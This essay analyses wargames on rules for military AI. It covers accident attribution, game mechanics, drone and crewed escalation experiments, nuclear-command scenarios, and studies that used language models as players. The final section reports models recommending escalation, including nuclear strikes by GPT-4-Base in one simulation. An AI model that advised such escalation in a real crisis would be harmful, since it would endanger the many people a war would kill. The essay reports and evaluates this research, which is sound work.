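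Sun also gives scenarios a larger role. He suggests that joint exercises focus on unintended escalation along land borders or in contested waters, even though no set of scenarios can cover every plausible future. Sisson designed her model partly to get away from scenarios. She says it discourages descriptions of events, "actual and imagined", because much of the discussion of military AI is either too technical for policymakers or too abstract and often circular. Her categories help a group notice what it has left out, but they are less useful for finding out how people will behave under a rule. A list of initiators would not have led anyone to consider the smoke on the convoy road.

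The other reply came from Xiao Qian of CISS, who welcomes the ranking as a rigorous way to start a conversation but thinks the main obstacle is a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". She proposes that each side define the sensitive areas where it will not cooperate and stop enlarging them, and that the two sides work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles and best practices. On this view, two states could agree on a perfect ranking and still refuse to exchange the information the resulting rules would require.

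Colin Kahl, an American participant who also replied to Sisson, points out that software with military uses may run on both civilian and military networks, and that an observer usually cannot tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. Two states might agree to deal with AI-enabled drones first but be unable to identify the drones the agreement covered.

### The killing of a pilot

The Green-Land and Blue-Land exercise shows how a scenario can change the kind of rule a group wants to write. According to the former US official who described it to DefenseScoop, the Chinese participants in this unofficial dialogue preferred to start with broad principles. The Americans used scenarios and case studies to argue that principles alone would not help either military in a real emergency.

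In one roleplay between Green-Land and Blue-Land, an algorithmic error caused one country's weapon to hit the other's aircraft and kill the pilot. Part of the exercise was for the weapon's owner to prove that nobody had meant to attack. The participants quickly recognised that in a relationship as tense as that between the United States and China, neither side would believe such an explanation. The country that lost its pilot would assume the killing was deliberate.

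A principle is little help at this point. Green-Land may have sincerely promised to keep its weapons under human control, but a government planning an attack could have made the same promise. The official concluded that a state can prove an accident only if it has already done extensive work on safety standards and on making its technology transparent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Blue-Land's leaders initially think there is a 20% chance that the killing was accidental. In 100 such cases, they would expect 20 accidents and 80 deliberate attacks. Green-Land issues a denial. It would do so after all 20 accidents and all 80 attacks, because a guilty government also has every reason to deny what it did. The denial therefore rules out none of the cases, and the chance of an accident stays at 20%.

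Now suppose Green-Land can produce convincing evidence of an accident, such as test records and a log of what the weapon's software detected. If such evidence is available in 80% of accidents, and a state could fake it after 10% of deliberate attacks, Blue-Land would expect to see it in 16 of the 20 accidents and 8 of the 80 attacks. Since 16 of those 24 cases are accidents, the chance that this killing was accidental rises to 67%.

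| What Blue-Land sees or assumes (illustrative) | Chance that the killing was accidental |
|---|---|
| A bare denial | 20% |
| Evidence available in 80% of accidents and fakeable in 10% of attacks | 67% |
| The same, but available in every accident | 71% |
| The same as the second row, but fakeable in only 5% of attacks | 80% |
| The same as the second row, but Blue-Land starts at 5% instead of 20% | 30% |
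| No evidence, although Blue-Land expected it in 80% of accidents | 5% |

With these numbers, Green-Land gains more by making its evidence harder to fake than by always having some. A rule could therefore do more good by protecting records from tampering than by requiring more of them. For example, Green-Land might deposit a sealed copy of its test results with a third party before it deploys the weapon. However, the last row shows that once both sides expect evidence, an honest government whose log burned in the wreckage looks guiltier than it would have without any rule.

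If Blue-Land is already convinced that Green-Land wants a war, the same evidence leaves it thinking the attack was probably deliberate. The 10% is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a government that knew which records would clear it could put more effort into forging them.

Even if the evidence is genuine, it may be politically damaging. In his reply to Sisson, Sun proposes a log of errors, including cases where an autonomous drone misidentifies a target. Such a log could support Green-Land's claim that the weapon malfunctioned, but it could also show that Green-Land's commanders knew about the fault and used the weapon anyway. They might then escape the murder charge only by admitting to recklessness, and a state that foresees this may prefer to keep poor records.

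The group's two practical conclusions follow fairly directly from Blue-Land's position. Blue-Land needed standards for testing, so that a state would have credible records before an accident, and standards for investigating the accident afterwards. DefenseScoop's source suggested that an investigation might follow a death or the loss of a major asset, such as a tank or a ship. The other state would want to know that investigators would find the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. Demanding that the weapon be withdrawn makes sense even if Blue-Land fully accepts that the killing was an accident, since a weapon that killed one pilot by mistake could kill another.

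If this process led to the testing practices of December 2024, the exercise also helps explain why those practices cover accidents as well as tests. Later proposals also address accidents. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, recommends that the two governments agree, before a crisis, on procedures for notifying each other of an incident and consulting afterwards. Kahl suggests a pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime. The pledge might prevent some accidents, but it would also make Green-Land's defence more awkward, because Green-Land would have to say either that a person authorised the shot, which Blue-Land would call deliberate, or that nobody did, which would break the pledge.

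The account of the exercise comes from one anonymous American, who calls it "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" and credits his own side with persuading them. A Chinese participant might remember it differently. The Americans also chose scenarios to show that principles were inadequate, so the exercise partly demonstrated what they already believed. The conclusion could still be right, and the reasoning about a denial holds without any roleplay. The roleplay probably made that reasoning harder to ignore, because someone had to try to explain a pilot's death to the other side in person.

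### Deciding what happens next

The roleplay could begin after the weapon had struck, with the accident already fixed by the scenario. In a wargame, someone has to decide the outcome of each order, and the REAIM game used a mixture of argument and chance to do this.

The game's players represented two invented states, the Republic of Korbash and the Kingdom of Idaska, along with companies, an aid organisation, a drug cartel, insurgents and cyber criminals. They competed in a large city, a resource-rich Arctic region and cyberspace. Each of the three turns covered 6 to 12 months, and between turns the story jumped ahead several years so that new AI capabilities could appear. Players attached these capabilities to their units as hidden cards, which they revealed only when they wanted to use them.

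Suppose Idaska orders a drone swarm to find insurgents in the Arctic. Its players explain why the order should succeed, perhaps because their drones have software that recognises vehicles in snow. To claim that advantage, they must turn over the card for it. The other teams can argue that the order will fail, and the facilitator then sets the chance of success in steps of 10%. If it is 70%, the target number is seven, and Idaska succeeds by rolling seven or lower on a ten-sided die on which the zero counts as ten. Side effects are likely to be better the further the roll falls below seven, and worse the further it rises above it.

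A zero is the worst roll, and whoever rolls it must roll again. If the second roll is six or higher, or another zero, the order suffers a "critical miss", and the facilitator describes an additional mishap, which may be a fatal error in the AI. Each order has a 5% chance of a critical miss (1/10 × 5/10). On either of the two land maps, six factions could each give two orders a turn, or 36 orders over the whole game. If they used all of them, the players on that map could expect about two critical misses, with an 84% chance of at least one. Most students would therefore see a serious failure, which suits a game meant to teach them that such failures happen.

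Combat follows a stricter table. With a target of seven, a roll of one to four destroys the defender, a five puts it out of combat for the turn, and a six forces it to retreat. A seven is a stalemate, and higher rolls push back, disable or destroy the attacker. This attack has a nominal 70% chance of success but dislodges the defender only 60% of the time. Even at a nominal 100%, a roll of zero produces a stalemate.

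These game rules work well for teaching but would be a poor test of a proposed rule about AI. The chance of a critical miss is always 5%, whether an army has tested its drones for two years or bought them last week. If a group played the game with and without a strict testing standard, critical misses would be equally likely both times. The facilitator could only account for the standard by setting a higher target number.

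The effect of a testing standard would be hard to see in play. Suppose the facilitator decides that the standard raises the chance of success from 60% to 70%. If the group replays an order and keeps the original roll of a ten-sided die, the result changes only if that roll was a seven, so nine times out of ten the standard would seem to make no difference. The group could roll hundreds of times to see the effect, but it would only find the ten percentage points that the facilitator had assumed. It would learn more from the players' arguments, which might include a reason the standard would fail that nobody had considered.

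Another option is to let experts decide the outcomes. In a wargame about Chinese pressure on Taiwan, the Atlantic Council used a control team made up of a scholar and former American officials and military leaders. One member, a retired naval officer, had directed many games on undersea warfare. Such a team's judgment about whether one submarine would detect another is more credible than a die roll. But most of the team's members had served the same government, and a former American intelligence analyst led the team that played China. They could easily have shared a mistaken assumption about how Chinese commanders would act.

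Whichever method a group uses, it should write down the reason for each result, because the same result can lead to different rules depending on its cause. If a drone hits the wrong ship, for example, the group may propose better testing if the umpire says the software failed, or a limit on speed if the umpire says an operator had too little time to intervene.

### Writing the rule first

The CNAS workshop departed from the usual order by starting with draft measures. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, had written them, and the participants used a scenario to look for weaknesses in them.

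One idea behind the project was an "autonomous incidents agreement". The argument for it is that militaries have no established procedure for an accident involving a system that nobody was directly controlling. Kahn (2023) argues in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* that states need a framework to turn to after such an accident, with "off-ramps" that let both sides back away from a conflict. The model is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent incidents between their navies.

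The drafters spent much of their time finding provisions in existing agreements that were written for vessels with people on board. Under the 2014 memorandum between the United States and China, for example, commanders should not shine lights at another vessel's bridge or lasers at its personnel. The memorandum does not cover blinding a drone boat's cameras or jamming the link to its operator, so *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) includes a proposal to avoid interfering with the sensors and control systems of uncrewed craft. Existing rules also specify radio frequencies that an uncrewed vessel may be unable to use, and Shugart proposes working frequencies that allow crewed and uncrewed craft to communicate.

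Another proposal would let a state announce that it has lost control of a craft. Green-Land could have used such a rule. A warning before a collision is more useful than an explanation afterwards, because the other ship can move away even if its captain doubts the warning. But a government could abuse the rule by announcing a "malfunction" and then deliberately sending a drone boat towards a rival's fleet.

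Shugart developed the South China Sea scenario with Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the exercise. According to Founders Pledge, one attendee remarked that people had probably spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than on all previous days combined. This was only an impression, but it suggests that the participants knew of little earlier work.

Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to agree to them or broke its promises. Shugart told the outlet that the United States would give up little, since it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway, and that a public declaration would put pressure on China. Shugart also said that predictable American craft would at least not add to the confusion, much as a careful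 driver has fewer accidents even among reckless ones.

These arguments are plausible, but Shugart could have made them all without playing a scenario, so it is unclear how much the exercise added. He acknowledges that China might become more suspicious if the United States announced the rules first.

However, Shugart writes that scenario exercises also suggest the draft measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when uncrewed systems could have a stabilising role. A government that wants to show resolve can shoot down a drone without killing anyone, and its rival can accept that loss more easily than the death of a crew. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the report that came out of the project, calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, more forceful than a protest but less dangerous than an attack on people. If a rule kept drones out of the area, both sides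 might have only crewed ships to confront each other with.

A result like this makes an exercise worthwhile because it identifies a drawback of the rule. It also fits a recommendation in the report that either side should be able to exempt its uncrewed systems from every measure except the ban on carrying nuclear weapons, at any time and for as long as necessary. The exemption might make the agreement easier to sign, but it would let each side suspend most of the measures just when an accident was most likely to start a war. Announcing the exemption might also alarm the other side.

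CNAS also asked whether a rival could check compliance. Observers can see a drone boat's position, movement and markings, and sometimes whether it is armed, but they cannot readily tell whether a person is controlling it or under what conditions its software will open fire. That counts against the draft's "shoot second" declaration, because a rival could find out whether the promise was true only by shooting first. Markings that show a vessel's level of autonomy also call for caution, because outsiders cannot confirm that they are accurate.

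The report does not apply this test consistently. It lists the presence of nuclear weapons on an uncrewed craft among the things that are hard to verify, yet it recommends that both countries agree not to put them there. The harm a mistake could cause may justify an exception, but the exception would require the same sort of trust that the report advises negotiators not to depend on.

For the project, CNAS assumed that by the 2030s there would still be no agreement to ban or significantly curtail uncrewed systems in international waters and airspace. Its reasons included that autonomy is mostly a matter of software and that armies already rely on remotely piloted craft. But participants who accept that premise are unlikely to propose a ban. A group that wanted to compare confidence-building measures with a ban would have to include a version of the crisis in which a ban exists.

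### Playing it again

Schneider's design comes closest to a replay, because groups considered the same crisis under different rules. But each group also had different members, so a group that avoided a war might have had better rules or more cautious people. Having the same players repeat a scenario avoids this problem, but they already know what is about to happen. An officer who has seen the drone hit the lorry will be more careful the second time, even if the rule is useless.

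A group could reduce both problems by running the scenario several times with new players and assigning the rule to some sessions at random. The organisers could also change details that don't affect the rule, such as the time of day or which vehicle turns out to be civilian. This takes many more people than a single workshop, but it is feasible. The Project on Nuclear Issues, a programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, ran its tabletop exercises eight times in a year with a total of nearly 150 people. It used two fictional regional crises to study decisions about new surveillance and warning technologies. A similar series could compare sessions with and without a hotline.

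Rival experts who meet for two days have much less freedom to replay a scenario. They may need most of that time to agree on what happened in the first play and what their draft should say. A replay could also undo the agreement they have just reached, because it invites someone to break the rule in front of the people who wrote it. A modest version would take an hour. The organizers would give the draft to the players who have most to gain from evading it, restart the scenario just before the accident, and ask those players what they would do now.

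## What have games with human players shown about escalation?

Working groups propose hotlines, markings for drone boats and pauses for human review because they expect military AI to make crises harder to control. Few researchers have tested that expectation on human decision-makers. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, noted how little research there was on AI's effect on military choices. The results of the published games also seem to conflict. In one, fast machines escalated a conflict further than anyone intended. In another, officers who had lost a drone were much more restrained than those who had lost an aircraft and its crew.

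### Four routes to escalation

The most familiar worry is that autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict faster than commanders can intervene. Suppose two navies each station armed drone boats near a disputed reef and set them to return fire automatically. One boat's software mistakes a warning shot for an attack and fires. If the boats fire every five seconds, and a commander needs three minutes to receive a report and send an order, each boat can fire 36 times before anyone stops it. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper from a study group at Harvard's Belfer Center, that autonomous weapons cut the time between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds.

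Speed matters more when striking first is an advantage. CNAS argues that this is the case in naval missile warfare, where a surprise salvo can turn the smaller fleet into the larger one. For example, a fleet of eight ships that sinks four of its rival's ten then outnumbers it eight to six. A commander who fears such a salvo may not wait to find out whether the drone boats fired by mistake. However, CNAS concedes that few major wars have grown out of accidental encounters between ships or aircraft.

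Another worry is that machines will misread signals. Governments communicate in a crisis partly by moving their forces, and the same move can be a threat or a precaution. Extra reconnaissance flights, for instance, may mean that a state is preparing to attack or that it fears a surprise attack. RAND, an American policy research institute, expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially when the other side is trying to calm things down.

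An error can also be mistaken for a deliberate act. In the roleplay about Green-Land and Blue-Land, nobody would have believed that the pilot's death was an accident. Mishra and colleagues describe a version in which the responding side's own software makes the error. It classifies harmless activity as hostile because its data is incomplete or misleading, and it recommends a premature response.

Finally, a government may take risks with a machine that it would not take with a crew. Mishra and colleagues think this could lower the threshold for fighting and make escalation more volatile. The effect on escalation is less obvious, because a government that doesn't mind losing a drone may be quicker to send one into danger but also has less reason to retaliate for its loss.

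### Machines that could act first

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* drew on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is the clearest support from a game with human players for the worry about speed. But one game can show only that such escalation is possible, and a game's organisers influence how fast the machines are and what they do. The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, has also run games about the danger of trusting AI too much, according to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

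The players also changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve and commitment, a use of autonomy that the usual argument about speed leaves out. A government might put its bombers on alert for the same reason, but a rival can see bombers being loaded and cannot readily see a software setting. A navy that switches its drone boats to automatic fire to show determination therefore takes on the extra risk immediately, even though the rival may never notice the signal.

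If the navy announces the change, the rival may doubt it or may see it as a threat, as the navy intended. Either way, requiring human operators to approve the first shot in a crisis would remove the most dangerous part of the gesture, and the navy could still show resolve by sending more boats. RAND's result supports such a rule better than it supports a general promise of human control, because players who had control chose to give some of it away.

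RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker security commitment. This apparent conflict may arise because allies and adversaries look for different things. An ally might be reassured by a large fleet of drones, while an adversary might reason that it could sink a few without starting a war.

### A lost drone and a dead crew

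In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) starts from this contrast. The two events differed in many ways besides the crew, so Lin-Greenberg built a game in which only the aircraft differed.

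He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American planning cell at a regional air operations centre. Katunia, an invented state in a territorial dispute with an American ally called Dakastan, had just shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty whose four crew members had all died. The scenario was otherwise identical, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

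| What the team did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Feared that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Feared that a weak response would harm America's reputation | 3 | 2 |

The split over strikes is about as sharp as seven teams can produce. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes regardless of what they lost, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg still treats the games mainly as evidence about how people reason, because seven teams are too few for reliable statistics.

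The discussions suggest two reasons for the difference. Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. Players who lost a crew were angrier, and an Army colonel said "the gloves are off". But all the teams spent most of their time on practical questions, such as how to prevent the next attack. The drone teams thought the loss was too small to justify strikes that might start a war, while the others thought that failing to strike would encourage Katunia to kill more Americans.

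The drone teams still took the attack seriously. One sent a show of force towards the contested region, and another planned to escort future drones with fighter jets and threatened to retaliate if Katunia attacked again. Those escorts would have put pilots within range of the same missiles, so a response that looks restrained at first could lead to a pilot's death in a later attack.

Lin-Greenberg followed the games with a survey experiment on 158 American military officers. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site, and on average they chose milder ones after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. Even when the pilot had been rescued or captured, they wanted a stronger response than they did for a drone. This makes it less likely that the game's result came only from the four deaths in its scenario.

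The historical record is more mixed on what happens after crews die. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. That response fits the games well. But when North Korea killed 31 Americans in a reconnaissance plane in 1969, the United States mobilised a large force and did not strike. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy also did not bomb the missile sites after a crewed spy plane was lost, though he was prepared to if it happened again. Lin-Greenberg's players were planners advising a commander, and presidents may be more cautious than their planners. The games are better evidence that people respond differently to losing a drone and losing a crew than that a crew's death will lead to strikes.

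The findings would support a rule, or at least a habit, of using unarmed drones instead of crewed aircraft for reconnaissance near disputed borders. States could also agree that losing a drone does not by itself justify a strike. One objection is that such an agreement would encourage people to shoot down drones. Lin-Greenberg accepts this and demonstrates it in a further wargame. He also expects a state to lose patience if repeated losses start to affect its operations, which would happen sooner if it had few drones.

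Whether using drones instead of crewed aircraft reduces the overall risk of escalation depends on how many more incidents there are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would shoot down two crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 50% chance of leading to strikes. The expected number of rounds of strikes is one. If the same rival feels free to shoot down 30 drones, each with a 5% chance, the expected number rises to 1.5, even though each incident is a tenth as likely to lead to strikes. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports that Lin-Greenberg's later book describes drones as creating new rungs on the escalation ladder. The added rungs give a government more points at which it can stop escalating, but also more ways to begin.

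### A rival with unknown AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had promised to defend Orange State against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, one of which received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple had AI capabilities but not how it used them.

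The crisis had three rounds. In the first, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. The third began with a threat to use nuclear weapons and much wider conventional strikes, including attacks on Green's early-warning radars. Unknown to the players, CSIS had scripted Purple's moves in advance, so Purple would escalate however cautiously they behaved.

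Knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to most of what CSIS measured. In the first round, players who knew and players who did not both combined diplomacy with other measures, and their responses were similarly forceful overall. The two groups did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation in either later round. The exception was that players who did not know how Purple used AI chose a stronger conventional response in the third round. They called this escalating to de-escalate, and hoped that one decisive blow would make up for what they did not know.

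That exception is interesting, but it may be due to chance. CSIS reports six comparisons. If the intelligence made no difference, and the comparisons were independent with a 5% chance each of a false positive, at least one false positive would appear about 26% of the time. The first round gives some support for a real effect. Players chose from the middle of the escalation scale in 60% of cases when Purple's AI was unknown and 36% when it was known, apparently because they wanted to probe a rival they did not understand. The experiment is therefore worth repeating, perhaps with the comparison that produced the exception chosen beforehand.

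CSIS claims too much when it concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own". Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the exercise could not show how they would have treated a rival without it, and CSIS itself recommends adding a group to test this. The rival, Purple, also never used its AI during play, because the script had already set Purple's moves. With only 29 participants, finding few differences between the groups is weak evidence that none exist.

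The players' discussions were more informative about misread signals. Both groups sent extra reconnaissance to see what Purple was doing, although they recognised that Purple might misread it as preparation for war. CSIS suggests that software trained on past crises would probably not classify it that way, since states increase reconnaissance far more often than they go to war. But a military that fears a surprise attack may deliberately make its warning software more sensitive, and it would have few past wars to check that setting against. A rule requiring states to announce reconnaissance surges through an agreed channel would help, at least when the state doesn't want to hide them.

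CSIS draws a more ambitious lesson for arms control, that states should map where AI informs each other's decisions and set norms for attacks on the systems that nuclear rivals use to process data and make decisions. An attack that cuts off new information could leave a rival's leaders with outdated advice from their software while they decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

The players showed why governments might resist both ideas. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking its decision systems to slow the crisis, including by fooling the software that advised its leaders. They saw such attacks, which the proposed norms might forbid, as a way to avoid disaster. They could also plan the deception because they knew something about the AI. A state that discloses where it uses AI may reassure its rival, but it also shows the rival which systems to fool.

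### The technology or the game?

RAND's result and Lin-Greenberg's conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different machines. The Predator in Lin-Greenberg's game has no crew on board, but people control it remotely, so its loss didn't show how autonomous weapons behave. RAND's game included systems that could act at machine speed. An autonomous drone could combine the two findings, since losing it would kill no crew but it might fire too quickly.

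Whether the machine is the target or the attacker also matters. In Lin-Greenberg's game, a drone was attacked and nobody died. In the Green-Land roleplay, an uncrewed weapon killed a pilot, and its lack of a crew did not make his death more acceptable to his country. The restraint that players show over a lost machine does not protect against escalation when a machine kills people. This distinction would favour different rules for unarmed drones, which might safely replace crewed reconnaissance aircraft, and armed drones, which CNAS suggests keeping out of defined zones.

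The design of each game limited what it could show. Katunia never answered the teams' plans, a loss of realism that Lin-Greenberg accepted to avoid adjudicating between opposing sides. The game therefore could not produce a sequence of rapid strikes and counterstrikes, whatever weapons it included. CSIS's script allowed a sequence, but the players' choices could not change it. These two exercises measured what people choose when someone else escalates, but not whether those choices would have ended the crisis or made it worse.

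The instructions given to players also affect what a game can show. The Hoover Institution (2023) asked players in a fictitious US-China crisis set in 2026 to respect the structure of the game even where it seemed unrealistic. Most wargames need some such request to keep players from arguing with the organisers. But if a game's premise is that drones fire within seconds, players who accept it cannot object that their navy would never allow that. The Hoover Institution's October 2025 event on how AI might affect US-China crises was a panel discussion, so it produced expert opinions but no decisions by players.

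A better test would use Lin-Greenberg's method but also give some teams an incident with a remotely piloted craft and others the same incident with an autonomous one. The craft would be attacked in half the games and kill someone in the other half. If the teams had live opponents, the organisers could also see whether a required pause before returning fire shortened the conflict or merely let the other side shoot first. Researchers who use machines as players have similar trouble tracing the cause of what they see. League and Dawson (2026) answer the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, with "We Don't Know."

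### Scenarios that nobody played

The Belfer study group examined AI in military bargaining and crisis diplomacy, a subject well suited to wargaming, but its paper describes no game of its own. The wargame it cites as evidence of escalation is a Stanford exercise with language models, so its account of how people might lose control of a crisis rests on argument and examples.

The account may still be right, and it covers failures that the human games left out. Mishra and colleagues imagine a system instructed to neutralise as many enemies as possible, which attacks crowded but unimportant targets and ignores a more valuable one with fewer soldiers. The software has followed its instructions, so an investigation that looked only for a malfunction would find nothing. Mishra and colleagues also warn that an enemy could corrupt the training data or deceive the system's sensors during a crisis.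 A paper can list and compare several such failures, while a played scenario usually has room for one.

The group's 11 recommendations include stress tests under simulated combat conditions, continued monitoring after deployment, and international testing standards. These would help catch the system that counts bodies, provided testers check whether its choices serve the commander's purpose as well as whether it reaches its numerical goal. The call for explainable AI would be harder to carry out. The group recognises that a state might see a disadvantage in adopting it alone, and proposes including it in multilateral arms control agreements. A game could have explored that problem by giving one side slower but explainable software and seeing whether its players kept using it after the first attack.

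Unplayed scenarios are most useful for studying nuclear command, since there are few real cases and much of the detail is secret. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* contains the four scenarios from a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders. More than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society discussed in groups how AI would affect strategic warning, the updating of target lists, and decision support in each scenario.

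| World | AI in nuclear command | Agreements between states | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but only humans can order a launch | Nearly all nuclear-armed states accept common assurances | Leaders rely too much on software when time is short |
| AI Arms Race | Updates target lists in real time | None | False detections and cyberattacks outpace human intervention |
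| Human-Controlled Stability | Mainly logistics, maintenance and planning support | Declarations, transparency and reporting | AI spreads quietly into intelligence filtering |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the United States and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | No enforceable norms | Cautious states feel pressure to catch up |

The institute wrote both worlds with working agreements as fairly stable and both worlds without them as unstable, and it asked participants not to "fight the scenario". The exercise therefore cannot show that agreements would prevent a nuclear crisis. The institute also asked the groups more useful questions, such as which eight to ten decisions or events between 2025 and 2030 would lead to each world, and which safeguards would reduce the risk once that world arrived.

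The scenarios can also expose gaps in a promising rule. Many governments could accept that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi did in 2024. In the world of human-controlled stability, a government could keep that promise while letting AI decide which intelligence reports deserve attention. A president could then make the final decision without ever learning that the software had set aside the one report that would have identified the attack as a false alarm. A rule to prevent this would have to cover the information that reaches the decision-maker, for instance by requiring a warning channel that bypasses the software.

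The rules in the most cooperative world also have a gap. Its states forbid AI to change or recommend nuclear target lists, but let it help commanders refine their response options. If the software presents three options that would each destroy a different set of missile bases, it has in effect recommended three target lists, although its operators could say they had asked only for options. The scenario doesn't resolve this conflict, but a group could play it out by giving one team the software and ten minutes to respond to a warning, then asking another team to decide whether the first had broken the rule.

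## Can language models stand in for the players?

Organisers put language models into wargames for two reasons. One is to replace officers, who are expensive and hard to gather, and this works only if the model plays roughly as the officers would have. The other is to study the model itself, because a military staff might consult it in a real crisis. For that purpose, the model doesn't need to resemble a person. If it recommends a nuclear strike that no general would contemplate, it is a bad substitute for a general, but the finding is useful to a staff that was about to rely on it.

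Armed forces have been interested in such advice for some time. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that the Pentagon set up a task force on generative AI in summer 2023 and chose Scale AI in February 2024 to help test models for military use.

### Eight nations and a nuclear option

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran an early experiment that later researchers often refer to. They invented eight nations named after colours, and in each run, copies of one model made the decisions for all eight. Each of the 14 turns represented one day. A nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences. Five models each played three scenarios 10 times. The scenarios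 began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

The table gives averages per simulation for the scenario with no opening incident. The escalation score adds up points for a nation's actions each turn: 60 for a nuclear attack, 28 for other violence, 12 for non-violent escalation, 4 for posturing and minus 2 for de-escalation.

| Model | Escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear attacks |
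|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base lacked the later training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. It once generated "I just want to have peace in the world" as the reason for a nuclear attack. The other models usually behaved more sensibly, but their escalation scores could rise by more than half in a single turn, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted the jumps.

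These models are long obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest. The experiment also had no human players. Rivera and colleagues point to other wargames in which people were more cautious, but those people faced different crises and options.

### The same crisis for experts and models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) dealt with that problem by giving people and models the same game. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait, set in 2026. In the first move, each team set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon against Chinese militia boats surrounding an American carrier group. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams of six players in 80 games for every version of the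 instructions.

Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less by this count. But the count gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the weapon operate fully automatically, and matching the experts on a minor economic action does not make up for that.

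Lamparth and colleagues also varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's level of training. Neither had a significant effect on the experts' responses, but crew training did affect GPT-3.5's. A working group that used GPT-3.5 to test a training requirement could therefore have concluded that the rule would change commanders' decisions when it would not.

The simulated discussions were also unconvincing. The simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when told to. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony". Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did. This is a serious fault in a substitute for human players, because organisers invite people with different backgrounds in the hope that they will disagree.

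GPT-4 behaved quite differently in an earlier game at George Mason University. The game, held in December 2023, also simulated a Taiwan Strait crisis. A committee of human players and a committee played entirely by GPT-4 each managed the crisis, and human players acting for China responded to each committee separately. According to Jaffer and Jones, the human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through a blockade, while GPT-4 tried to limit the confrontation. China then backed down against the humans, but against GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

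Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution contributed to the attack, but this was a single play, and they acknowledge its faults. The China team consisted of Americans and heard some of the human committee's conversations, so it knew more about one opponent than the other. The human committee had also decided not to defend the islands by force. At most, the game is a warning that a cautious adviser does not guarantee a peaceful outcome, since the other side reacts to the caution.

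The game's more useful result was that GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications strategy that the human players had not considered, although it ignored some of the questions put to it. The players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if a staff member or an AI assistant had raised them.

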